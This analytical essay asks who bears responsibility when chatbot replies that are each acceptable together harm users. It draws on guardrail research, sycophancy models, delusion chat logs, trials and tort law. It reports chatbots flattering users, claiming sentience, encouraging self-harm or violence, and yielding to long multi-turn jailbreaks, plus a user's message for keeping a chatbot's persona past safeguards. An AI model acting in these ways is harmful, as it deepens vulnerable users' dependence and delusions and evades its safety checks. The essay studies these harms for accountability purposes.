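# Who is responsible when a chatbot's acceptable replies add up to harm

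## What does it mean for acceptable replies to add up to harm?

Cumulative conversational harm is harm to a user that comes from a pattern of chatbot replies, none of which breaks the provider's rules on its own. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it, and people use them for company and advice as well as for work. Researchers worry about harms including delusion, emotional dependence, withdrawal from other people and suicide. Responsibility for these harms is hard to assign because holding someone to account usually starts with a particular wrong act, and in these cases nobody can point to one.

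In an invented case, Marta has moved to a new city for a job. In the first week she tells a chatbot that her colleagues went to lunch without her, and it replies that this sounds lonely and asks what happened. In the second week she wants to get out of a dinner with her sister, and it drafts a kind message for her. In the third week she writes that these chats are easier than talking to people, and it replies that everyone needs a place to think aloud and that she can come back any time. Then she asks whether it is all right to see less of people who drain her, and it answers that boundaries are healthy. By the fifth week she is writing at three in the morning. The chatbot offers a breathing exercise and keeps chatting when she asks it to. By the seventh week she has stopped phoning her sister, sleeps five hours a night and spends most evenings with the chatbot.

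Show any one of these replies to a careful reviewer and the reviewer would pass it. Several are what a good friend might say. A friend, though, would probably have asked about the sister by week four. (Marta might have withdrawn anyway, and lonely people may simply use chatbots more. Proving which it was is a hard problem of its own.)

Real accounts follow a similar pattern. *Position* (2026), which argues for language models built around users' well-being, reports that families describe weeks of growing reliance, lost sleep and social withdrawal, and rarely a single catastrophic reply. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) documents related patterns in the chats of people who reported psychological harm. Several lawsuits also allege such patterns.

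### Turns, sessions and checks

A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply to it. A session is a whole conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, defines a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that marks its source. The model takes this list as its input, so the tenth reply depends on the nine before it. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, OpenAI shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not know which parts the model still has.

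Providers' rules come in layers. The 2025 Spec put root rules that nobody could override at the top, most of them prohibitions, such as those on behavior that could cause direct physical harm. The next layers were, in order, rules that OpenAI could vary (by the user's age, say), instructions from businesses that build on the model, the user's own instructions, and guidelines that context alone could override. OpenAI replaced that version in October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents a new one organized around five values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it has a subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. Providers can therefore write rules about context, but rules about a single reply are easier to test, and testing has mostly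 focused on those.

A turn-level check is a safety test that judges one turn without the rest of the conversation. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) used one. The researchers sent each model a series of prepared user messages and kept the whole conversation in the model's input. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, then graded each message and its reply on a three-point scale. The researchers gave the classifier a description of the user's situation but deliberately left out the conversation history. This was reasonable, because a grader that has seen nine good replies may grade the tenth too leniently.

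Companies have also counted individual responses. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behavior the company wanted. That may well be a real improvement, but it would not help Marta, because none of the responses she received fell short.

The alternative is a session-level check, which judges the conversation as a whole, or a user's conversations over time.

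### A formal definition

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define the gap between the two kinds of check precisely. They call it conversational risk accumulation. Write a session as S = (t₁, t₂, …, tₙ), where each turn tᵢ pairs a user's message with the reply. Let y(S) equal 1 if the session as a whole violates some target policy, and 0 if it does not. Let g(tᵢ) be a risk score between 0 and 1 that a turn-level check computes from that turn alone. The session exhibits conversational risk accumulation if:

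1. y(S) = 1, meaning that the session is harmful;
2. the highest g(tᵢ) in the session stays below τ, the limit for a single turn;
3. there is a score G(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), which also uses the turns before tᵢ, whose highest value reaches θ, the limit for the session.

G uses only the past, so a provider could compute it during the conversation and step in before the end. But the third condition is weaker than it looks, because a function that gives every session a score of 1 would satisfy it. A provider needs a G that also keeps harmless sessions below θ, and finding one is most of the difficulty. The second condition depends on the choice of τ, since a low enough τ would remove the problem, but only by making the check block much of ordinary conversation.

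Mishra and colleagues mostly have in mind users who want something forbidden. Such a user splits a prohibited request into innocent-looking questions, wears down the model's refusals, or collects harmless facts about a stranger until they identify him. The victim in these cases is someone other than the user. Marta is both user and victim, and there may be no policy about whole sessions for her chats to violate, so y(S) has to mean that the user ended up worse off. A transcript alone cannot establish that. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study by Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), points out that attacks have an adversary, a clear criterion of success and an identifiable point of failure, while psychological risk may have none of these. Psychological risk also depends on facts about the user that the monitoring system does not have.

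Mishra and colleagues' closest example to Marta's case is a student who asks a chatbot for a hint, then for more specific guidance, and eventually for the full solution. Each request can look reasonable, but by the end the chatbot has done the thinking the assignment was meant to make the student do.

Long conversations also go wrong in ways that do not fit the definition. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *compositional* behavior, where each reply looks benign but the repetition causes harm, from *emergent* behavior, which appears only after several turns. A test that stops after one prompt misses both, but a live check on every reply can catch the emergent kind. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) ran three models against a simulated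 user who kept pressing for specialized medical advice or information about weapons. The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the first reply to 15–44% at the fifty-first. A classifier labeled each of those later failures unsafe on its own, but it would have labeled every reply to Marta safe.

Some replies fall in between because their meaning depends on what came earlier. A low-calorie meal plan is ordinary help for most people, but it can harm someone who described an eating disorder twenty turns ago. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) scores replies from −3 to 3 and gives −2 to a reply that has no harmful wording but conveys harmful content in the full conversation. A single reply is still at fault in these cases, though the fault is only visible in context.

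### Why adding up the risk is not enough

A provider might try to fix this by keeping a running total. Suppose a turn-level check scores eight turns at 0.2 each, with a limit of 0.5, so all eight pass. If each score is an independent probability that the turn does harm, the chance that all eight are harmless is 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. The chance that at least one turn in the session does harm is therefore about 0.83, well over the limit.

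The same calculation also gives long, harmless chats a high score. Forty turns at a risk of 0.05 each, which might be an evening of recipes and spreadsheet formulas, come to 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87, higher than the dangerous chat. Simply adding the risks also wrongly ranks the harmless chat higher, at 2.0 against 1.6.

The same problem appears in measured rates. Akpinar and colleagues built detectors for eight behaviors that could plausibly lead to psychological harm, such as claiming to be conscious or asking the user to stay because the chatbot would be lonely. Their best detector flagged 14.9% of replies in a set of conversations linked to delusions, and 1.5% in a random sample from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with earlier OpenAI models. Even at the lower rate, about 45% of forty-turn chats would contain at least one flagged reply, assuming flags are independent.

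Treating turns as independent is also a poor assumption. In 705 of the delusion-linked conversations, Akpinar and colleagues found that once a behavior had appeared, it appeared again in the next reply 3.6 to 7.3 times as often as its overall rate would predict, depending on the behavior. This clustering lowers the combined risk because the bad turns are concentrated in fewer sessions. If each turn in the example depends only on the one before it, and a harmful turn makes the next one 3.6 times as likely to be harmful as the average turn, the dangerous session's combined risk drops from 0.83 to about 0.52, while the harmless session's drops only from 0.87 to 0.83. The correction makes the ranking worse, because the harmless session now outranks the dangerous one by a wider margin. This is only an illustration, since a flag on a behavior is not a probability of harm.

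The more basic mistake is to treat each turn as a separate chance of harm. No single reply harmed Marta. The reply about boundaries matters because she had already skipped the dinner, and the three o'clock chat matters because of both. If each reply correctly scores zero, the total is also zero. Akpinar and colleagues reasonably exempt conventional pleasantries from their definitions, and the replies to Marta would probably trigger none of their eight detectors. Detecting her case would require information that no single reply contains, such as the order of events, the hours she keeps and whether she still talks to anyone else.

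Mishra and colleagues ran into a version of this with their simplest session score, a weighted average of three signals: how far the topic has moved, how much the chatbot has disclosed and whether its refusals are declining. They compared 750 escalating attacks with 132 ordinary chats, all three turns long. When one of each was picked at random, the attack had the higher score only about 8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ordinary people change the subject a lot, and every change raised the score. A small neural network that they trained on synthetic conversations did much better, at about 92%, on the same attacks and a somewhat larger set of ordinary chats. So history-based scoring can work, at least against attackers. The benchmark includes no one in Marta's position, so it doesn't show whether the scoring would work for someone like her.

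### One session, many sessions, millions of users

Harm can accumulate within one session, as the definition assumes. But seven weeks of chats would more likely be dozens of sessions, and harm would then accumulate through the chatbot's memory, meaning the notes or past conversations it carries from one session to the next. If those notes record that Marta finds people draining and likes reassurance, each new session starts where the last one left off. Checking whole sessions one at a time would miss this pattern, just as checking individual turns does.

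In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI grants that a message can seem harmless alone but be part of something concerning within or across conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes OpenAI's remedy, "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs. A specially trained model writes them, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. As of May 2026, this work covered suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so it did not cover a user who gradually becomes dependent without mentioning any of these.

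Harm can also accumulate across a population. Suppose a change in training makes a chatbot slightly more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with and flatter users at the expense of the truth or their interests. If this raises each user's chance of a serious breakdown by one in a million, there would be about 300 additional breakdowns among 300 million users. No transcript would show that the change had caused a breakdown, and none of the 300 people could easily prove that theirs was one of the additional ones, since some breakdowns would have happened anyway. Only a comparison of large groups of users could reveal the effect. Yet these small increases in risk have a common source, because every user is talking to a copy of the same model.

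Some researchers have begun to study chatbots at that level. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) estimates each platform's "response policy", meaning how its chatbot typically reacts over many turns when users disclose that they are vulnerable. This pattern may differ from the provider's written policy. Someone at the company chose the training that produced the pattern, or chose to release the model without checking for it.

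### Who might have to answer, and for what

Many people could share responsibility. The developer builds the model and the deployer offers it to users, though often one company does both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. (OpenAI's Spec uses "developer" differently, to mean a customer who builds on its model, and that customer is often a deployer.) Inside the company, executives set targets and release dates, while staff train the model, rate sample replies and write the safety tests, each handling a small part of the work. Investors supply the money and may press for growth. If the user is a child, her parents could also bear some responsibility. The user wrote one side of the conversation, but how responsible that makes her depends on her age, her state of mind and what she could have known.

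The question of which of them is responsible has at least four meanings. *Causal responsibility* means having made a difference. If Marta would have kept phoning her sister without the chatbot, then the chatbot is part of the cause, just as a storm can be the cause of a flood. *Moral blame* also requires that a person or organization knew or should have known what was happening, and could have acted otherwise. A worker who approved one kind reply among thousands is part of the cause but is hardly to blame. *Legal liability* means that a court can order someone to pay, even without personal blame, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake. A *duty to explain oneself* means having to tell the injured person and the public what happened, who knew about it and what will change. An airline has that duty after a crash even if it did nothing wrong.

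Questions about blame, causation and what a company owes often have different answers. When a company replies that no message broke its rules, it has a fair point about blame, since its staff need rules they can know in advance and follow. But that doesn't settle whether the product made a difference to Marta, or whether the company owes her money or an explanation.

Most of the legal argument concerns torts, which are civil wrongs for which an injured person can claim compensation. To prove negligence, the most familiar tort, the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by taking less than reasonable care, and thereby caused actual damage. Strict product liability makes the maker or seller of a defective product liable for harm the defect causes, without proof that anyone was careless, though the injured person must still prove the defect and the causal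 link. Lawyers often plead both together because a jury may find the product defective even if it finds that the company was careful.

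## How do long conversations go wrong, and do they hurt people?

Whatever the tort, the injured person has to link the chatbot's replies to the damage. That takes evidence that replies get worse as conversations go on and that this change hurts people. Researchers have a good deal of evidence about the replies but much less about their effect on people. Most of the evidence about people concerns either a few users who came to serious harm or a large number who chatted for about five minutes a day.

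### What changes as a conversation grows

Each reply in a conversation depends on the history before it, which grows with every message, while the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how it responds, stay the same. Models learn to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so if the first forty-nine replies were warm and agreeable, the fiftieth probably will be too. Salmani and Lewis simulated a user who kept pressing for forbidden help. They found that safe replies kept getting rarer even in stretches where the user's messages became milder, which suggests that the history matters as well as the latest message.

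Chatbots' agreeableness comes largely from training. After a model has learned from text, a company typically collects people's choices between replies, trains a second model to predict those choices, and uses its scores to reward the first. People often prefer replies that agree with them, so the process rewards agreement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, notes that companies now also train on material generated from written principles, but that human feedback is still central. Most of that feedback reflects what people like in the moment, which may not be what is good for them over months.

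Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that a classifier flagged as liable to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. Even a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. The researchers point out that people may simply like to defer to someone else's judgment, which need not be bad for them. But a company that learns from ratings will get little warning from users like Marta, who would probably have given every reply a thumbs-up.

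A chatbot's memory carries habits from one conversation into the next, and some users carry them over by hand. One user in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards. The user pasted the message it wrote into conversation after conversation, revising it along the way, so opening a new chat no longer cleared away the old context as it normally would have.

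Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), published after reports of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. In long ones, it said, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions an intention to die, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

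That example ends in a reply that breaks the rules, but another in the same statement is closer to Marta's case. A user says he can drive around the clock because two nights without sleep have shown him he is invincible. ChatGPT might take this as play and respond with curiosity, which breaks no rule but could subtly reinforce the belief. OpenAI said it was working on an update that would have ChatGPT explain the dangers of sleep deprivation and recommend rest.

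OpenAI has since reported progress. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026 it reported that further changes had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. If the 50% figure means that the share of safe replies rose by half, that share was at most two-thirds before the changes. In that case, the May tests must have been much harder than the October ones, and outsiders can't tell from the two announcements how reliable the safeguards are in an ordinary long conversation.

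### Tests that go past the first reply

Outside researchers have tested newer models on real conversations. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of chatbots' social behavior, sets out a design code and measures how often models break it. Under the code, a chatbot should not, for example, flatter the user, claim to have feelings, present itself as a replacement for human company, or use hooks to keep the conversation going. Psychologists, trust-and-safety practitioners and some attorneys involved in lawsuits over chatbot harm advised on the code. The benchmark covers nine requirements, each of which a judge can apply to a single reply.

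The main test uses 969 opening messages and 3,147 checks. Some of the messages come directly from WildChat, and others are rewritten from its conversations. Among 26 models, xAI's Grok-4.7 did best, failing 13.8% of checks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%. Giving a model more time to reason made almost no difference.

Huang and colleagues found 229 WildChat conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply met every requirement but a later one broke a requirement. At each turn, they gave a model the real conversation up to that point and had it write the next reply. Grok-4.7 failed 20.1% of these checks and GPT-6 Astra failed 24.0%. Grok-4.7 failed at least one check in 39% of the conversations, compared with 32% of the messages in a separate test of opening messages. All fifteen models given both tests did worse on the conversations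 by this measure.

Part of that rise occurs because a longer conversation gives a model several chances to fail the same check. The researchers also picked conversations that had gone wrong, so the results cannot show how often this happens. The changes in ranking are more informative. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 came fifth and sixth on opening messages but eleventh and fourteenth on the longer conversations, mainly because they flattered users and imitated human speech much more often there. The overall order of the models was still similar in the two tests, so a buyer could learn something from a model's first replies but could also misjudge it badly.

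A failed check means the chatbot did something that earlier research links to risk, but the user may have been fine. The *EUDAIMONIA* code is also stricter than companies' own rules. In its October 2025 announcement, OpenAI printed a model answer to a user who says he likes talking to AI more than to real people. The answer tells him that he deserves connection with others too, offers to be there "anytime you want to think out loud", and closes by asking what makes these conversations feel easier. OpenAI presents this as an improvement, and it is better than the reply Marta got in her third week. A judge applying the code might still mark the offer or the closing question as a hook.

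Harm like Marta's takes weeks, much longer than a five-turn conversation. *When Chatbots Accommodate* includes data from 110 people who talked once a week for four weeks with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and remembered earlier sessions. A language model labeled each user message by the kind of vulnerability it showed and each reply by type, such as advice, validation or a follow-up question. The researchers then estimated how likely each type of reply was, given what the user had just expressed.

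When users described inner distress, the probability that the chatbot would ask a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week, or roughly 25 points between the first week and the fourth. When outside events had caused the distress, it fell by about 6.5 points a week. Over the same period, the share of replies to inner distress that set a boundary, referred the user to outside help or pushed back rose by nearly 4 points a week. Most of that increase was boundary-setting, over a third was referrals, and only 8% was pushback.

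The researchers interpret this as the chatbot gradually withdrawing from helping someone in distress. They may be right, but the evidence also fits kinder explanations. OpenAI wants its models to refer people to outside help, and a chatbot that remembers a user's story may need to ask fewer questions, as a friend would. The mix of problems users brought did not change noticeably in later weeks, so that does not explain the shift. However, the study had no version of the chatbot without memory, so it cannot show that memory caused the shift, and the analysis did not track whether anyone felt better or worse. The drop in questions is still worrying, because Marta's chatbot needed to ask about her sister and didn't.

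For Character.AI and Replika, two companion chatbot services, the researchers used transcripts donated by users. After filtering, they had 98 conversations from Character.AI and 47 from Replika, with no week-by-week record. In response to inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to give practical help or advice, and 30 points more likely than Replika, which mostly asked questions. Character.AI had no dominant way of responding, probably because the data mixed many user-created characters. Some of these differences may come from who donated their chats. More troubling, GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions of people who scored high on depression, anxiety and loneliness. The difference was 27 points when those users described distress caused by outside events. The researchers call this finding exploratory.

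### How agreement can mislead a rational person

It is tempting to suppose that only someone already unwell, or very credulous, could come to believe something absurd because a chatbot kept agreeing. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested this with a mathematical model of a user who makes no errors of reasoning at all. The conversation runs in rounds, and each round has four steps:

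1. The user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are dangerous. She voices each side as often as she believes it, so if she thinks danger is 60% likely, she says "dangerous" 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts that bear on the question. Each fact points toward the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot chooses what to report. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, whether or not it is true. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it honestly.
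4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Then the next round begins.

Suppose that vaccines are in fact safe and that she starts out undecided. A reply that suggests danger is 3/5 ÷ 2/5 = 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe, so it multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by 1.5. One such reply raises her belief in the danger from 50% to 60%, and a second raises it to 69%. Once the replies suggesting danger outnumber those suggesting safety by twelve, she is over 99% sure.

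Her belief also affects which replies she gets. If q is her current belief in danger, the chance that the next reply suggests danger is πq + (1 − π) × 2/5. With an impartial chatbot, π is 0 and the chance is always 0.4, so in the long run she comes to believe the truth. With π = 0.8, the chance is 0.48 when she is undecided, so the reply is still slightly more likely to point toward the truth. But after a single reply pointing the wrong way, q is 0.6 and the chance becomes 0.56. From there, each wrong reply makes another more likely. The chatbot only agrees with what she has just said, without aiming to persuade her of anything, and which belief this strengthens depends on chance early in the conversation.

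Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy, π, and counted how many users ever became 99% sure of the falsehood. With an impartial chatbot, almost none did. The share was clearly higher at π = 0.1 and rose with π, reaching half at π = 1, where replies carry no information about the world. They also built a chatbot that made random false claims regardless of the user's opinion. It misled fewer users, so agreement does damage beyond that caused by inaccuracy. As a rough guide to real chatbots, they cite a 2025 study that found sycophancy in 50–70% of leading models' responses.

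They then tried two remedies. The first was a truthful chatbot, which could choose which fact to report but could not invent one. When the user says "dangerous", at least one of the two facts will suggest danger 1 − (3/5)² = 64% of the time, compared with 40% for a fact picked at random. A flattering chatbot that never lies can therefore usually find a true fact that supports the user. False certainty became less common but still increased with π. This part of the model bears most directly on acceptable replies, because a fact-checker could approve every message and the user could still end up certain of something false.

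The second remedy was to warn the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic, so that she estimates how sycophantic it is as she goes along. This helped a great deal when the chatbot was very sycophantic, because she could detect it and learned to discount what it said. A moderately sycophantic chatbot, with π between 0.1 and 0.5, still misled more users than an impartial one did. Sycophancy was harder for the warned user to spot when the chatbot was also truthful, since selected facts look more like ordinary evidence than made-up claims do. Two real cases are similar. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical breakthrough, both began to suspect their chatbots of flattery but kept spiraling.

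The unwarned user is "ideally rational" only in the sense that she reasons perfectly from the false premise that the chatbot is impartial. A user who correctly understands how the chatbot works cannot go wrong nearly as often. Bayes' rule implies that her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible at the start. The extra risk to warned users is therefore small, though Chandra and colleagues point out that it would still matter across a billion users.

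The simulated user also hears from nobody else, whereas Marta had a sister whose opinion would count as evidence. The model leaves out how people withdraw from others who might contradict the chatbot, and that withdrawal could make real spirals worse. It leaves out the newspapers, colleagues and doctors that stop most spirals, too. A simulation can show that agreement is enough to mislead a careful reasoner under stated assumptions, but not whether it misled any particular person.

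### What the chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* has the most detailed record of real people who came to harm. It covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The logs come from 19 people, many of whom the researchers reached through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has hurt them. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

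The researchers used a language model to label each message with up to 28 codes, and checked a sample by hand. The model agreed with the human majority about 78% of the time. Signs of delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of users' messages. The chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages, and attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. It told one person that a thought of theirs was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions. Most of its messages were sycophantic in some way, though the paper gives the share as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another.

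Users and chatbots reinforced each other much as the mathematical model would predict. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do so within the next three messages were 7.4 times their usual level, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times their usual level. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, but it is equally possible that people who were already attached talked both longer and more romantically.

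The chatbot responded inconsistently to users in crisis. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts toward others, it discouraged those thoughts in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two different figures for how often it encouraged them, 17% and 33%.

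Some replies in these logs encourage violence, which breaks any provider's rules, so the logs don't isolate harm from acceptable replies. But over a third of the chatbot's messages contained a summary that reflected the user's own words back, which is ordinary good listening. One participant began by using the chatbot to write fiction, as millions of people do, and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. The first bad reply in such a log would probably come well after the user had started to lose touch with reality.

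Logs like these can't be used to estimate how common such harm is, because the participants came forward after something had gone wrong and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. The logs also can't establish a cause, because nobody knows what would have happened to the same 19 people without a chatbot. Some might have become ill anyway and had delusions involving something else; people with schizophrenia were describing "influencing machines" in 1919. The same paper mentions a review of psychiatrists' case notes that identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful part. The review adds a clinical source to the self-reports, but it doesn't show what would have happened without a chatbot either. The logs do show that chatbots repeatedly said these things to people who were visibly losing touch with reality.

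### What happens when researchers run a trial

A randomized trial is the usual way to find out whether one thing caused another. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report one run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, with GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of chatbot type (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) and conversation topic (anything, personal or impersonal).

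On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the four weeks and spent slightly less time with others. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether the chatbot caused either change. Fang and colleagues suggest that holidays or the season might explain them.

The differences between versions were small and mixed. For a given amount of use, people with a voice chatbot were less lonely than people with a text one, by 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4, and less emotionally dependent on it. These advantages faded among heavy users. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but less dependent, which doesn't fit the idea that confiding in a chatbot makes people need it. The analysis adjusts for the time people spent chatting, but the version they received affected that time. People with the expressive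 voice chatted for 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for people with text. Adjusting for something that the treatment changes can distort the result of a randomized trial.

The most often cited finding is that participants who spent longer with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, socialized less, depended on it more and showed more signs of compulsive use, even after adjusting for their starting scores. But participants chose their own hours, and someone whose month was going badly may have chatted more because of it. The finding is therefore a correlation, and the trial's randomization does not strengthen it.

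The larger problem is that this trial studied much lighter use than the kind that worries people. Participants averaged a little over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. Some people in the chat logs exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. The trial was also too small to reliably detect rare outcomes. If a chatbot caused a serious breakdown in one user in 10,000, a trial of 981 people would have about a 9% chance of including even one such case.

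Other trials have found benefits. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* cites a randomized trial of a chatbot built for therapy, in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved significantly compared with people on a waiting list. The result is encouraging, but people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so the comparison cannot separate the chatbot's own effect from the effect of getting any help at all. The trial also tested a product designed for treatment, while most people who talk to a chatbot in distress probably use a general-purpose one.

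A company can reasonably point to such results, and they don't conflict with the logs. If a chatbot eased mild distress in thousands of people and deepened psychosis in a few, a trial that reports the average would show a benefit. The average is the right figure for deciding whether chatbots should exist, but it is little help in judging whether the company could have protected those few people with only modest drawbacks for everyone else.

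### How common are these patterns?

Only the companies can measure how often conversations go wrong across all their users, and two have published figures. Sharma and colleagues used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgments with the chatbot's, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. They also looked for signs that any of this had happened, such as a user acting on a conspiracy theory or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. OpenAI estimated what share of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of crisis or unusual attachment.

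| Source | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Weekly users with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Weekly users with signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
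| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with signs that a distorted belief had taken hold | 0.048% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users in 2025, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. These people showed signs of trouble while using ChatGPT, but some may have come to it for help and got it. OpenAI's announcement does not compare them with similar people who don't use ChatGPT, so we can't tell from these figures whether ChatGPT increases the number of people in trouble.

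The estimates are also uncertain. Suppose 7 users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis, and a detector flags all 7 but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. About 10 of the 17 people it flags will be false alarms. OpenAI makes the same point about rare conditions and warns that its figures may change materially as its methods improve. The clinicians it consulted agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

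Anthropic's study found that where beliefs about reality were at stake, conversations most often went wrong through sycophantic validation, and rarely through outright fabrication. Most of these conversations escalated as the user sought confirmation, received it and built on it. Chandra and colleagues had modeled this loop, and it appears in Anthropic's data from ordinary users who had not come forward as victims. Conversations in which users handed over moral judgments or decisions were more often stable, with people returning for one verdict or script after another. Those scripts were most often about relationships. A single drafted message to a sister would rate very low on Anthropic's scale, where the higher ratings are for people who delegate regularly.

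Risk also varied by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these distortions, compared with under 1% of those about software. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the share with at least moderate potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. The models had changed by then, but the people who left ratings, or how much they trusted the chatbot, may have changed too.

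These rates are probably too low for harm that builds up slowly. The classifier assessed one conversation at a time, for privacy, so it could not have tracked Marta's conversations from her first week to her seventh. It could detect actual distortion only when a user said something revealing in the same conversation, and most users whose beliefs had become distorted went on believing them. The classifier may also err in either direction. Over 95% of its scores fell within one level of the human ratings, but that standard is easy to meet on a four-level scale.

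To get better evidence, researchers would have to follow people over months and record how they are doing outside the chat. They could randomly assign some users a less sycophantic chatbot and compare how the two groups fare, which would be easier to justify than making a chatbot more sycophantic on purpose. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* asks companies to share anonymized records of harm with independent researchers, including borderline cases that never led to a complaint. Those records would help, but chat logs usually don't show what users do after they stop typing, such as whether they contact their family.

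## Can every step be permissible and the whole be wrong?

Suppose researchers did follow Marta for months and showed that the chats had left her worse off. The company could still go through the transcript with her and ask which reply it should not have sent. If nobody can name one, does it follow that the company did nothing wrong? Philosophers have argued about this kind of question for decades, using examples about torture, pollution and supermarket chickens. They were not writing about chatbots, and might not agree that their arguments apply to Marta.

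### A thousand harmless torturers

The best-known example is in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In what he calls the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers had one victim each. Every day each torturer turned the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim could not notice the effect of any single turn, but was in severe pain after a thousand. Then the torturers change their method, and each presses a button once, which turns the switch one notch on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no individual torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

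Parfit thinks these torturers act just as wrongly as they used to, and he gives two explanations. The first is that, if pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, each torturer adds about a thousandth of a severe pain to each of a thousand people, which adds up to the one severe pain he used to inflict on his own victim. Many people find unnoticeable pain hard to believe in, so Parfit prefers the second explanation, which doesn't need it. He argues that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it is "one of a set of acts that together harm ...". In a simpler case, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, given what the other did, but it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong.

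In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Julia Nefsky asks what makes an act part of the set that together causes harm. If turning my switch makes no difference to the victim, I can say that it isn't one of the acts that harm him. Parfit tried to define who belongs to the group, but Nefsky reports that he admitted in 1986 that his rules left out the acts he wanted to include. His principle correctly implies that the torturers act wrongly, but it doesn't fully explain why.

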